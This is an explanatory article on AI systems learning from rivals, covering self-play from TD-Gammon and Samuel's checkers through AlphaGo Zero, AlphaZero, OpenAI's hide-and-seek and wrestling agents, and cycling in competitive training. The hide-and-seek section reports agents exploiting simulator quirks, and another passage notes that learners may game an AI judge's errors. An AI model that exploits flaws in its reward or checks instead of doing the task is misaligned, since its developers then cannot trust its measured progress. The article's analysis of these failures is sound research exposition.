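# How rival AI systems learn from each other, and what it means for the pace of AI progress

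## What does it mean for rival AI systems to learn from each other?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn mostly from material that people supply, such as text they wrote, games they played, and answers they marked as good or bad. A system can also learn from another AI system by playing against it, working through problems it sets, training on weaknesses it finds in the learner, or imitating its answers. This is attractive because human text and attention are limited, while a computer can keep producing opponents and problems for as long as someone pays to run it.

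Gerald Tesauro had an early success with TD-Gammon, a backgammon program he built at IBM in the early 1990s. By 1993 it had trained on 1.5 million games against itself and could play nearly as well as the best human players.

### How TD-Gammon learned

TD-Gammon's core is a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in a board position and outputs an estimate of how the game will end. To choose a move, the program scores every position it could legally reach and picks the move that leads to the one with the best expected result. Researchers call such a rule for choosing the next action a policy.

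The weights start out random, so the first policy is random too. Training improves it by reinforcement learning: the system tries actions, receives a number called a reward that reflects how well things went, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. In backgammon the reward is the result of the game. It arrives only after the last move, which leaves the program to work out which of the earlier moves deserve the credit. As Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, explains, the program deals with this by comparing each estimate with the next one. After every move it changes the weights by

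$$w_{t+1} - w_t = \alpha\,(Y_{t+1} - Y_t)\sum_{k=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-k}\,\nabla_w Y_k$$

Here $w$ stands for the weights, $Y_t$ for the estimate at move $t$, and $\alpha$ for a small constant that sets the step size. The gradient $\nabla_w Y_k$ gives the direction in which to change the weights to raise the estimate at move $k$, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how far back a correction reaches. Suppose the network estimates White's chance of winning at 60% and, one move later, at 50%. The update lowers the earlier estimate and, by shrinking amounts, the ones before it. After the final move, the true result replaces $Y_{t+1}$, and over many games these results come to affect estimates nearer the opening.

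The same network chose the moves for both sides in backgammon. This is self-play, which *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) defines as training an agent "against itself or previous versions of itself". Backgammon suits self-play because it is zero-sum, meaning each side's gain equals the other's loss, so a single result can be used to score both players.

The network played randomly at first, so its first games lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in a normal game. Within a few thousand games, it had learned elementary tactics, such as hitting exposed enemy pieces and protecting its own. A version that received only the raw board position reached a strong intermediate level after 200,000 games, about equal to Neurogammon, an earlier program that Tesauro had trained on recorded games between experts.

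The version of TD-Gammon that challenged champions used Neurogammon's hand-made features, which encode concepts that human experts use, although popular accounts sometimes suggest it started from nothing. With these features, which Tesauro had added, more training and some looking ahead, the program went from losing 13 points over 51 games against leading players in 1991 to losing one point over 40 games against Bill Robertie, a former world champion. It also changed how people play. Experts had favoured a risky move called slotting for some opening rolls for 30 years, but TD-Gammon's analysis rated a different move higher, and slotting nearly vanished from tournaments.

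Tesauro gave the dice part of the credit. Random rolls pushed the games into varied positions. In a game without chance, he warned, a program playing itself might visit only a narrow range of positions and settle on a terrible strategy that happens to work against itself, and researchers had already met such failures in checkers and Go. (AlphaGo Zero, which mastered Go by self-play in 2017, shows that the obstacle was not permanent.)

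### From checkers to the Red Queen

Self-play is much older than TD-Gammon. In 1959 Arthur Samuel of IBM described a checkers program that learned to beat him after 8 or 10 hours of machine play. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* reports that he first had one player learn while it moved for both sides, with little success. He then split the program into two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its formula for scoring positions after every move, while Beta kept one formula for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's formula. If Beta won, Alpha received a black mark, and three black marks triggered a drastic change to Alpha's formula in case it was stuck in a dead end. After 28 games, people described the program as "a better-than-average player".

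A person still had to set the goal. Samuel specified that having more pieces is good, and he observed that if he had reversed the sign of that rule, the program would have learned to get better at losing its pieces.

He also expected Alpha to win less often as it improved, because Beta kept inheriting its improvements. In every later experiment of this kind, a contestant's record against a partner that is also learning may therefore be a poor measure of how good either has become.

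Biologists reached the same point by studying extinction. Leigh Van Valen found in the fossil record that a group's chance of extinction stays roughly constant however long the group has existed. In 1973 he proposed that this happens because a species' surroundings consist largely of other species, which are also adapting. He compared their situation to the Red Queen's country in *Through the Looking-Glass*, where it takes all the running you can do to stay in the same place. Under this hypothesis, as Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues (2014) describe it in *Running with the Red Queen*, species must keep evolving to survive their evolving enemies, but their average fitness does not change.

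*Arms races between and within species* (Dawkins and Krebs, 1979) describes the mechanism. An adaptation in a predator changes which prey survive, and the prey's counter-adaptation changes which predators get to eat. This exchange may escalate. It may also end when one side dies out, when one side reaches its best possible form first, or when both settle into a standoff, or it may cycle indefinitely.

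AI researchers borrowed both the idea of an arms race and its vocabulary from biology. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2024) argues that in an arms race between learning systems, most encounters are between systems of similar ability, so the difficulty rises as the learners improve. This is called an automatic curriculum, a sequence of tasks that grows harder without a person arranging it. The analogy needs some caution because biologists disagree about how common such races are. In *Reining in the Red Queen*, Vermeij and Roopnarine (2013) built a simple evolutionary game with three species and found that all three adapted continuously in only a very small minority of outcomes. Setting two learning systems against each other does not guarantee that they will escalate.

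The analogy does carry over to measurement. *MatrixWorld* (2023), which describes a software platform for pursuit games, points out that the success of one side, such as the share of prey that predators catch, need not rise during an arms race. Experimenters therefore need a yardstick outside the contest. Samuel compared his program's choices with the published moves of checkers masters, and Tesauro brought in champions. A common alternative is to freeze old versions and keep playing against them, usually with an Elo rating, a number for playing strength. If two players have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the formula predicts that A's average score (a win counts 1, a draw one half) will be

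$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

An Elo lead of 200 points predicts a score of about 76%. If two evenly matched systems improve at the same rate, they stay even with each other, but both score higher against saved earlier versions of themselves.

Even real improvement can be narrow. Dawkins and Krebs used the arms race to help explain why birds that cuckoos exploit are so good at spotting a cuckoo's egg but so bad at spotting the chick. For AI, the similar question is whether training also improves performance on tasks outside it, which is called transfer. TD-Gammon had no transfer because its network could only evaluate backgammon positions. A language model can attempt almost any task that someone can put into words, so its transfer can be tested.

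### Four ways to learn from another system

In all the cases so far, the system learns from an opponent. An opponent provides very little information, only a win or a loss and the positions that its moves create. It doesn't have to be a copy of the learner. Tesauro mentions a chess program that learned by playing Gnuchess, a separate, publicly available program. Researchers also train populations, which are sets of different policies that play against one another. A population whose members have assigned roles is called a league. But the members of a population usually come from the same laboratory and training process.

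A system can learn by solving problems that another system sets. Ideally, each task has a verifiable reward, meaning one that a program can compute without human judgement, for instance by running a test on some code. Researchers call the system that sets the tasks the proposer and the one that attempts them the solver. In *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), one language model plays both roles. As proposer, it writes small interactive programs for the solver to master, with a hint for each, and it receives a higher reward when the hint makes a large difference to the solver's result. Trivial or impossible tasks earn little because a hint doesn't change the result.

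An attacker looks for inputs that make another system fail, such as a request worded so that a language model breaks its rules. The defender's developers can then use the weaknesses it finds as training material. The attacker and defender may be copies of one model, separately trained models, or products of different companies. It can be hard to distinguish an attacker from an ordinary opponent. In *Digital Red Queen* (2026), for example, a language model writes short programs that compete to survive inside a simulated computer, and each new program has to face the best of the earlier ones.

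The remaining source is a teacher model. In distillation, a developer collects the teacher's answers and trains a student model to reproduce them. The answers may include the teacher's chain of thought, the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. Distillation is technically closer to Neurogammon than to TD-Gammon, because the student learns from examples of what to do, though the examples come from a machine instead of a human expert. It also has the weakness that Tesauro saw in copying people, since the teacher may be wrong. The teacher can be an older model from the same company or a competitor's product, and anyone with access to a model can record its answers without the owner's agreement. Several companies now dispute the practice.

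Two AI systems can be rivals in a contest, where one's success is the other's failure, or rivals in the market, where competing companies own them. Systems are seldom rivals in both senses. Most of the published evidence concerns contests between copies of a model, or between models with a common origin. Self-play involves copies by definition. Among the problem-setting systems that Liu and colleagues survey, Absolute Zero Reasoner (AZR), SQLM and Language Self-Play each use a single model in both roles, while R-Zero and Tool-R0 train two models that start from the same base. Market rivals appear in this evidence mostly as teachers. One likely reason is that a laboratory can run and adjust its own model as often as it can afford to, but can usually reach a competitor's model only through a paid service.

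Copies are convenient because they are evenly matched, but they also share the same gaps. Liu and colleagues warn that a model that sets its own problems without outside material cannot pose challenges beyond its own knowledge, and may amplify its own errors. Results from copies are therefore uncertain evidence of what two independently built systems would gain from each other. They could understate the gain, because a different system may expose gaps that a copy shares, or overstate it, because a different system may be too strong or too weak to teach anything.

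### What "faster" can mean

The claim that AI systems learn faster from each other than from humans can mean that they need less calendar time, fewer examples, less computing power, or less human labour. TD-Gammon does very well on some of these measures and badly on others.

Self-play clearly takes less calendar time than playing against people. Tesauro notes that a test against human masters usually yields a few dozen games, so nobody could have arranged 1.5 million of them. But self-play requires many more games than human learning does. At ten minutes a game, a person would need more than 28 years without sleep to play 1.5 million, and champions need far fewer. Early self-play games also teach less than recorded expert games, because they consist of hundreds of senseless moves and one result, while experts make a sensible move at nearly every turn.

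Playing all those games also required computation, which a file of recorded games does not. Tesauro wrote of "massive computing power" for training, and Tech Monitor, a trade publication, reported that the program ran on an RS/6000 workstation, though that was a modest machine by later standards. The raw version needed no expert games, but the near-champion version drew on human labour through the features that Tesauro had already designed for Neurogammon.

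Samuel had run into the same conflict. One version of his checkers program learned by memorising positions, and he estimated that it would need at least 20 times the 53,000 it had stored to play the middle of the game noticeably better. He called the machine time this would take "inordinate", but added in a footnote that, though expensive, it would still be shorter than the time a checkers master probably spends learning the game.

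Labour plays a larger part in training language models. Liu and colleagues cite press reports that major laboratories were considering budgets above $1 billion a year for training environments, the interactive tasks in which models practise. A model that writes its own environments replaces some of the labour of building them with computation. Whether this saves money depends on the relative prices of labour and computation.

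Distillation gives the student's developer a real shortcut, which may save time, computing power and labour all at once. Much of the saving exists only because someone else has already trained the teacher, so an estimate of how fast AI as a whole can advance has to include the resources used in that training.

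## Why can an AI opponent teach faster than people can?

An AI opponent has three advantages over a human one. It can stay at the learner's level, which keeps the results of their games informative. It can play millions of games in the time people need for a few dozen. It can also keep improving after the learner has surpassed every human player and has no stronger human games to learn from. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used all three advantages in AlphaGo Zero, its 2017 program for the board game Go, and compared the result with a network that had learned from people.

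### Why an equal opponent is the most informative

Suppose a program earns +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and wins with probability $p$. Its average reward is $2p-1$. The variance, which measures how widely the rewards spread around that average, is

$$1-(2p-1)^2 = 4p(1-p)$$

The spread matters because many reinforcement learning methods compare games within a batch. The AI plays the batch, and the method makes moves from games with above-average reward more likely and moves from games with below-average reward less likely. If every game ends the same way, none is above or below average, so the method changes nothing. In a batch of 8 games, this happens with probability $p^8+(1-p)^8$.

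The Elo formula, turned around, gives the rating lead that goes with each win rate:

$$R_A - R_B = 400\,\log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}$$

| Win rate | Elo lead | Variance of the reward | Chance that 8 games all end alike | Most information in one result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1.00 | 0.8% | 1.00 bit |
| 90% | about 382 | 0.36 | 43% | 0.47 bits |
| 99% | about 798 | 0.04 | 92% | 0.08 bits |

A game between equals can carry one bit of information, as much as one toss of a fair coin. When a program wins 99% of its games, each result carries only about 0.08 bits on average, so the program needs at least twelve results to collect as much information. The same is true of a program that loses 99% of its games, so by this measure a beginner and a world champion get equally little information from playing each other.

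Human opponents can't keep up with an AI that improves quickly. In January 2017 AlphaGo Master, a DeepMind program that had first learned from human games, beat leading Go professionals 60–0 online. If those had been training games, a method that learns by comparing results would have had nothing to compare, because every result was a win. In self-play, where a program plays against itself, the opponent improves whenever the learner does, so the win rate stays near 50% at any level of skill.

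High variance is not enough for learning, though. Two players who settle their games by tossing a coin also have a variance of 1, and neither can learn from the results. The calculation also covers only the final result, but a much stronger player can still teach through individual moves if the learner can tell which ones were good. AlphaGo Zero learns much of what it knows this way, from a search that runs before every move.

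### How AlphaGo Zero learned

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and the player who controls more of the board wins. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) recalls that Go programs had been stuck around strong amateur level for years, and that specialists expected a program of grandmaster strength to take at least another ten years. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. That version, now known as AlphaGo Lee, first learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved by self-play. AlphaGo Zero learned by self-play without using the human games.

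*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, *Nature*, 2017) describes a single neural network with two outputs. The first, $\mathbf{p}$, gives a probability for each possible move. The second, $v$, is a number between −1 and 1 that estimates who will win. TD-Gammon's network had only the second kind of output, so it could evaluate a position but had no direct way to suggest a move.

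Before each move the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations one at a time. For every move $a$ that it considers in a position $s$, the search stores three numbers: the network's probability $P(s,a)$, the number of visits so far $N(s,a)$, and the average value $Q(s,a)$ of the positions it has reached through that move. Each simulation starts from the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest $Q(s,a)+U(s,a)$, where

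$$U(s,a) = c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

and $c$ is a constant that controls how widely the search explores. The bonus $U$ favours moves that the network rates highly and that the search has seldom tried. It shrinks as a move collects visits, so the average value $Q$ gradually takes over the choice. When a simulation reaches a position that is new to the search, the network evaluates it once, and the program updates the averages along the path that led there.

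After 1,600 simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds, the program converts the visit counts into new move probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. Suppose the network at first gives move A a probability of 60% and move B only 10%. The search finds that A leads to poor positions and spends more simulations on B. If B ends with 1,200 visits and A with 300, the new probabilities are 75% for B and about 19% for A. The network now has a better answer than its first guess, without anyone having supplied it.

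Silver and colleagues report that the search usually picks much stronger moves than the network alone. It does not always do so, because it relies on the network's own value estimates. Even at the end of training, the network reached an Elo rating of 3,055 when it simply played its most probable move and 5,185 when it searched first.

The program plays both sides until the game ends and records the result $z$ as +1 or −1 from the point of view of the player to move. It then adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss

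$$l = (z-v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log\mathbf{p} + c'\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises a wrong estimate of the result. If the network estimated a position's result at 0.2 and the player lost, the term is $(-1-0.2)^2 = 1.44$. The middle term is smallest when the network's move probabilities match those from the search. The last term, with a small constant $c'$, keeps the weights small so that the network does not just memorise the games it has played. Training moves the network towards the search's choices, which makes the next search stronger and gives the network better choices to learn from.

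This is how AlphaGo Zero avoids much of the problem of deciding which moves deserve credit for a win. TD-Gammon had to pass the final result back through a chain of estimates, but AlphaGo Zero also has a target for every move. Dwarkesh's introduction to *Eric Jang*, his interview with a robotics researcher who has rebuilt AlphaGo, contrasts this with a simple way of training language models. A model trained that way may write more than 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and receive one reward, so the training method has to work out which tokens led to the right answer.

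The program also needed protection against the danger Tesauro had described, that a program without dice keeps visiting the same few positions. DeepMind added chance in two places. For the first 30 moves of a training game, AlphaGo Zero picked moves at random, in proportion to how often its search had visited them. After that, it almost always took the most visited move. DeepMind also mixed random noise into the network's probabilities at the start of every search, so that every legal move had some chance of being tried, though the search could still reject bad ones.

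Finally, the developers had to decide which version should generate the games. After every 1,000 training steps, the newest network played 400 games against the best one so far, and it took over only if it won more than 55% of them. A 55% win rate is a lead of about 35 Elo points, and an equally strong network would pass by luck about 2% of the time. Samuel's checkers program had a similar rule for its players Alpha and Beta, but it relied on one game, which is a much weaker test. Earlier researchers had warned that self-play could make a program's strength swing back and forth or wipe out its skills. Silver and colleagues saw neither problem in this run.

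### Self-play compared with human games

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. After 36 hours it overtook AlphaGo Lee, which had trained for several months. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 under the conditions of the Lee Sedol match, with two hours of thinking time for each player.

DeepMind then trained a larger AlphaGo Zero network from scratch for 40 days and 29 million games. It matched AlphaGo Master after about 21 days and finished with a rating of 5,185. AlphaGo Master was rated 4,858 and AlphaGo Lee 3,739. AlphaGo Fan, which had beaten the European champion in 2015, was rated 3,144. Under the Elo formula, AlphaGo Zero's 327-point lead over AlphaGo Master gives an expected score of 87%. It scored 89% in a 100-game match between the two.

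These ratings depend partly on games against people. Ratings based only on games among AlphaGo versions came out unrealistically high, so Silver and colleagues included the results of the matches against Lee Sedol and the European champion, Fan Hui.

AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design than AlphaGo Lee, so these results do not isolate the effect of learning from a machine. In the paper's tests, changing the design alone added more than 1,000 Elo points. Silver and colleagues therefore trained another network with AlphaGo Zero's design to predict human moves, using a collection of amateur games. Comparing these two networks is the most direct test of the two ways of learning.

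The human-trained network predicted 54.3% of the moves in a separate set of human professional games, compared with 49.0% for the self-play network of the same size. It also started out as the stronger player, but the self-play program was beating it within the first 24 hours of training and ended up far ahead. Predicting human moves well includes predicting human mistakes, so the network that does it best isn't necessarily the stronger player.

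The two networks also had to predict who won the professional games. Silver and colleagues write in their main text that the human-trained network predicted the winners better, but their table of errors shows the opposite, with a mean squared error of 0.207 for the human-trained network and 0.177 for the self-play one. This discrepancy doesn't affect the claim about playing strength.

It is harder to say how much of the difference came from the opponent. The human-trained network had a fixed collection of games to study, while the self-play program kept generating new ones at its current level. The training targets also differed, because for each position the human record gave only the one move a player had chosen, while the search gave a probability for every move. The experiment supports self-play combined with search, but it cannot show that playing against an equal would have been enough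 without the search.

Which method is faster depends on how long the program trains. In the first hours, learning from people was faster, because even amateur games contain sensible moves. A developer who needed a decent Go program within a few hours would have done better with the human games.

The order in which AlphaGo Zero learned Go supports the same conclusion. After three hours it concentrated greedily on capturing stones, as human beginners do. After 19 hours it had learned the fundamentals of which groups of stones live or die and how to hold territory. But it understood ladders, long capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, surprisingly late. Ladders are among the first things human players learn, so a human teacher could have saved it some time.

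The advantage later reversed. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several corner sequences that professionals use, and 47 hours into training it played one of these most often. It then came to play a previously unknown variation more often, one it could not have learned by imitating recorded games.

Conventional chess programs give each piece a fixed value, much as Samuel's checkers program rewarded having more pieces. AlphaZero, DeepMind's more general successor to AlphaGo Zero, had no such rule. According to DeepMind's *AlphaZero*, the program seemed to give less weight to the number and value of its pieces, and it would give some up early for an advantage that came much later.

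Human games limit a program that only imitates them, but a program can start with them and go beyond them through self-play, as AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Master did. AlphaGo Master used the same learning algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero, but it also used hand-made features and a different way of evaluating positions. AlphaGo Zero's lead over it is therefore weak evidence that human games hold a program back in the long run. The stronger practical argument for doing without human data is that it is often missing. Silver and Hassabis (2017) point out that human knowledge may be too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable for some problems.

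### What the speed cost

Each self-play game takes little computation, but the method needs a great many of them. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2018), the full account of AlphaZero, reports that DeepMind used 5,000 tensor processing units (TPUs), chips that Google designs for neural networks, to generate the games. Training the network took only 16 TPUs of a newer type. Almost all the hardware went into producing experience, which a system that learns from existing human games doesn't have to generate.

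AlphaZero became known for mastering chess in four hours, the time it took to overtake Stockfish, a leading chess program. It trained on 5,000 chips, so those four hours amount to 20,000 chip-hours, or more than two years of work for a single chip. The table converts the full training times in the same way.

| Game | Training time | Program overtaken | Time to overtake it | Game-generating time on a single chip |
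|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | Stockfish | 4 hours | about 5 years |
| Shogi (Japanese chess) | 12 hours | Elmo | 2 hours | about 7 years |
| Go | 13 days | AlphaGo Lee | 30 hours | about 178 years |

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the paper, gives 44 million training games for chess. Over nine hours, that is about 1,360 games a second, each using less than four seconds of one chip's time. No group of human opponents could come close to that rate. But the training took only nine hours mainly because so many games ran at once. A developer with 50 chips would have needed more than five weeks to run the same number.

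Repeating such work has since become much cheaper. Eric Jang told Dwarkesh that KataGo, an open-source project, cut the computation needed to train a very strong Go program from scratch by a factor of 40. With language models to help write the code, he said, someone can now do with a few thousand dollars of rented computing what once took a DeepMind team and millions of dollars. Jang was not sure whether KataGo is stronger than AlphaGo Zero, so the factor of 40 may not compare programs of equal strength. Anyone who rebuilds AlphaGo today also starts with a published method that works, which DeepMind had to pay to develop.

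### Why Go suits the method

Go has exact rules, a perfect simulator and a clear winner, and AlphaGo Zero's training relied on all three. Its search used the rules to determine which moves were legal and what position would follow each one. As Jang explains to Dwarkesh, human players finish a game by agreeing that it is over and which stones belong to whom, and they play on if they disagree. DeepMind instead trained AlphaGo Zero under the Tromp-Taylor rules, which let a computer score the game without any such agreement.

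Nobody can list every legal move in a negotiation, so a search can't compare all the options. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, partly removed the need for exact rules by learning to predict the effects of its moves. However, it still practised in games where the real rules determined what happened and who won.

A simulator computes what would happen after an action without anyone taking it. The rules of Go determine the result of every move exactly, so a practice game is the same as a real one. A simulated road is only an approximation, and a driving program may learn to exploit errors in the simulation that don't exist on a real street. Practising in the real world avoids this problem but is slower. A robot that physically tried 1,600 continuations before every movement, at one second each, would need almost 27 minutes per movement. It would also have to undo the effects of each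 attempt before making the next.

Every game of Go has a clear winner, and that result supplies the $z$ in the training loss. Chess results can be less informative, even when the players are closely matched, because strong players often draw. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6 in its 1,000-game match against Stockfish, so the other 839 were draws. If a draw earns 0, the variance of the reward in that match was about 0.14, lower than for a player who wins 90% of games in which draws are impossible.

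Go's symmetry is also convenient for training, but it proved less important. Rotating or reflecting the board does not change a position's meaning, so AlphaGo Zero could make eight training examples out of one. This does not work in chess, because pawns move in only one direction. AlphaZero did without this technique in all three games and still won 61% of its Go games against the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero.

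DeepMind used the same general method for each game but trained a separate AlphaZero network for each, with skills specific to that game. It acknowledged that AI systems highly skilled at one task often failed when the task changed even slightly. People have also found weaknesses in Go programs that play at superhuman strength, and researchers disagree about what AlphaGo Zero implies for general AI.

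Both players in Go can also see the whole position, and one player's gain is the other's loss. Silver and colleagues say their approach applies most directly to games with these properties. In poker, where players hide their cards, the same visible position can call for different moves depending on what the opponent holds, so a search that assumes full knowledge of the position would give the wrong targets.

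Many useful tasks, such as writing essays, have no fixed rule that a program can apply to pick a winner, so a person or another AI system has to judge the results. If people judge, training slows to the speed at which they can read, and their ability to recognise good work limits what the learner can gain. An AI judge could be much faster, but the learner would be training on the judge's mistakes, and exploiting those mistakes might be easier than writing a better essay.

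## When does competition keep producing new skills, and when does it stall?

Competition made AlphaGo Zero better at Go, a task DeepMind had chosen in advance. In environments that allow a wider range of actions, competitors can also push each other to develop skills that their developers neither rewarded nor expected. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known case, OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment.

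### Six strategies from one simple game

One to three hiders and one to three seekers move around a simulated area with boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls. Players can grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. A game lasts 240 time steps. The seekers can't move for the first 96, which gives the hiders time to prepare. On each later step, the hiders get +1 if all of them are out of sight and −1 if a seeker sees any of them, and the seekers get the opposite. A player loses 10 points for straying too far outside the area. Players get no reward for touching a box or a ramp.

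All the players used copies of one neural network, which learned by self-play. Its strategies appeared in this order:

| Strategy | Team | Games played by then |
|---|---|---|
| Running away and chasing | Both | Early in training |
| Building a shelter from locked boxes | Hiders | about 25 million |
| Using a ramp to jump into the shelter | Seekers | about 100 million |
| Locking the ramps far from the shelter | Hiders | about 110 million |
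| Riding on top of a box to the shelter | Seekers | about 380 million |
| Locking all the unused boxes first | Hiders | later still |

Baker and colleagues had expected the contest to end with the locked ramps, which seemed to leave the seekers with no way over a wall. Instead the seekers dragged a box to a locked ramp, climbed from the ramp onto the box and rode it to the shelter. This worked because of a quirk in the simulation. A player could push itself along even when it wasn't on the ground, and a box it was holding underneath it moved too.

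New strategies appeared at a very uneven pace. The hiders learned to counter the ramps after only about 10 million games, but the next new strategy took another 270 million. In a separate measurement with the standard settings, training took 132 million games and 34 hours to reach the ramp defence.

The number of stages also depended on the environment and the size of the teams. When the researchers removed the walls, only four of the six stages appeared, and when they also cut each team to one player, only two did. Progress stalled too when the network learned from too little play at a time. The standard version used 64,000 short stretches of play, and versions that used 16,000 or fewer never reached the ramp defence.

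Training of this kind rewards any strategy that wins, including those that exploit errors in the simulator. For example, some hiders learned to leave the play area behind a shield of boxes. Baker and colleagues also think the game as it stands probably has no seventh stage, because the room offers limited possibilities.

Changing the rules can still produce surprises. In one variant, the hiders had to protect food from the seekers, and the researchers expected them to build a large fort around it. Instead, the hiders used the preparation time to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes.

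### What carried over to other tasks

Baker and colleagues gave the trained players five new tasks in the same simulated world. They compared the players with networks that started from random weights and with networks that had earlier trained without an opponent, earning rewards for reaching unfamiliar situations.

The hide-and-seek players did slightly better than both the exploring networks and the networks that started from random weights on three tasks: locking a box and returning to the starting point, locking four boxes in an order they had to discover, and placing boxes on marked spots. They did slightly worse than the exploring networks at keeping count of boxes that had moved out of sight. They matched the networks that started from random weights at building a shelter around a cylinder, but took slightly longer to reach that level.

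The shelter result is odd because the hiders had built shelters over hundreds of millions of games. Baker and colleagues suspect that the network stored its skills in a tangled form that further training could not easily reuse. Players saved from the first stage, before any use of tools, did about as well on the two building tasks as players from later stages. First-stage players did very well at counting, but later ones lost the ability. Ability grew with the stages only on the navigation and memory tasks, and sixth-stage players did 20% better than first-stage ones at returning to the starting point. The six strategies are real progress at hide-and-seek, but they are much weaker evidence of progress at anything else.

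An earlier OpenAI experiment found a larger carry-over. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017), simulated humanoids and four-legged "ants" wrestle in a ring, and a player wins by knocking its opponent down or pushing it out. Random flailing would almost never win a match, so players first earned small rewards for basics such as staying upright, and these rewards faded out early in training. The humanoids then developed a stable fighting stance and learned to knock opponents over with their heads. In one run, a wrestler learned to step aside at the edge of the ring when its opponent charged.

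Bansal and colleagues then removed the opponent and hit a humanoid wrestler with gusts of simulated wind, which it had not encountered in training. In the weakest wind it stayed up for an average of 372 out of a possible 500 steps, compared with 179 for a humanoid that had trained alone to walk. In the strongest wind the averages were 123 and 95. The comparison somewhat favours the wrestler, because it had practised holding its ground while the other humanoid had practised moving forward. A humanoid trained alone to stand still would have been a fairer test of what the opponent added.

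### Why an opponent can keep supplying problems

*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) explains such results with a one-player version of Go. The player has to surround as much of the board as possible, so the best solution is to put stones all along the edge. Once the player has found this solution, it has nothing left to learn. Adding a second player makes it a game that people have studied for thousands of years.

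Researchers who want an AI system to keep learning usually have to build new tasks for it, which is slow. Leibo and colleagues call this the "problem problem". A competitor can supply new tasks as a by-product of its own learning. In a hide-and-seek experiment, once the seekers learned to use ramps, an ordinary shelter stopped working, so the hiders faced a new problem in the same room. They didn't need a special reward for trying new things, because their old behaviour now earned less reward. This kind of automatic curriculum can move a learner off a strategy it would otherwise have kept using indefinitely.

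The approach now works outside simulation. In 2026, researchers at the University of Zurich and Google DeepMind trained racing drones in a simulated league, according to *Import AI 460*, a newsletter by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. The drones learned to block opponents, give way when overtaking was unsafe, and allow for turbulence behind other drones. Training took about 27 hours on a single consumer graphics card. The researchers then raced real drones against Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion. They report that in one-on-one races their drone always completed the course, while he averaged 53% completion.

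These are the developers' own results from only five one-on-one trials, and Schaepper had just a couple of hours of practice. He usually trailed and took growing risks to catch up, so some of the gap reflects how a person reacts to losing. A computer on the ground, rather than on board, flew the drones over a network. Still, the researchers say that training against varied opponents halved the collision rate compared with the best systems trained alone, an improvement that the win rate doesn't measure.

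### How competition goes round in circles

Leibo and colleagues stress that an automatic curriculum is not guaranteed to produce progress. Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest example. Suppose a learner starts with rock, and each new version trains only to beat the one before it. The second version plays paper, the third plays scissors and the fourth plays rock again. Each new version always beats its predecessor, so the training record looks perfect, but the fourth version is no better than the first.

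Now suppose each new version trains against all the earlier ones, with equal weight. After rock comes paper, and then paper again, because it beats rock and draws with itself. With one rock and two papers in the archive, paper and scissors would do equally well. If the learner changes its move whenever there is such a tie, it next adds three scissors, then three rocks, then three papers, and so on. The archive develops like this:

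| Versions in the archive | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17% | 33% | 50% |
| 15 | 27% | 33% | 40% |
| 105 | 32% | 33% | 34% |

Game theorists call this method fictitious play. The three moves' shares of the archive approach one third each. This mixture is the game's Nash equilibrium, and no opponent can beat it on average. Only the archive as a whole approaches this mixture, though. The newest version still plays a single move, so an opponent who plays the counter to that move always wins. To get the benefit, a developer has to use the whole archive, for instance by picking a version at random for each game.

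In complicated games, learners can cycle through the same strategies because they forget. As a network adjusts to its current opponent, it may lose the skill that beat an earlier one, and then the earlier strategy works again. Forgetting matters when an opponent that the learner used to beat can now win, but it can also be harmless, as when AlphaGo Zero dropped some of the corner sequences it had rediscovered.

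The wrestlers had a related problem after very long training. They did well against the opponents they had trained with but not against opponents from a separate training run. Researchers call this overfitting, which means learning the peculiarities of the training material instead of skills that work more widely. The wrestlers' win rates also went up and down during training as each adapted to the other's latest habits.

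A contest can also stall because one side gets too good. In another of Bansal and colleagues' games, two ants start face to face and each tries to be first to reach the goal behind the other. When each ant trained only against the newest version of its opponent, one pulled ahead early and the other never recovered. The loser had almost no wins to learn from, and the winner was under little pressure to improve. If both sides have identical roles, training an agent against exact copies of itself avoids this problem.

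### A ladder and a cycle

Most games are neither as orderly as a ranking nor as circular as rock-paper-scissors. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, prove that a large class of two-player games splits into exactly these two parts. Let $\phi(v,w)$ be the probability that program $v$ beats program $w$, minus one half. Then

$$\phi(v,w) = f(v) - f(w) + c(v,w)$$

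Here $f$ is a rating, so $f(v)-f(w)$ is the ladder of skill. The remainder $c$ is the cycle. It averages zero over all opponents for each program, so any advantage it gives a program against some opponents is offset by a disadvantage against others.

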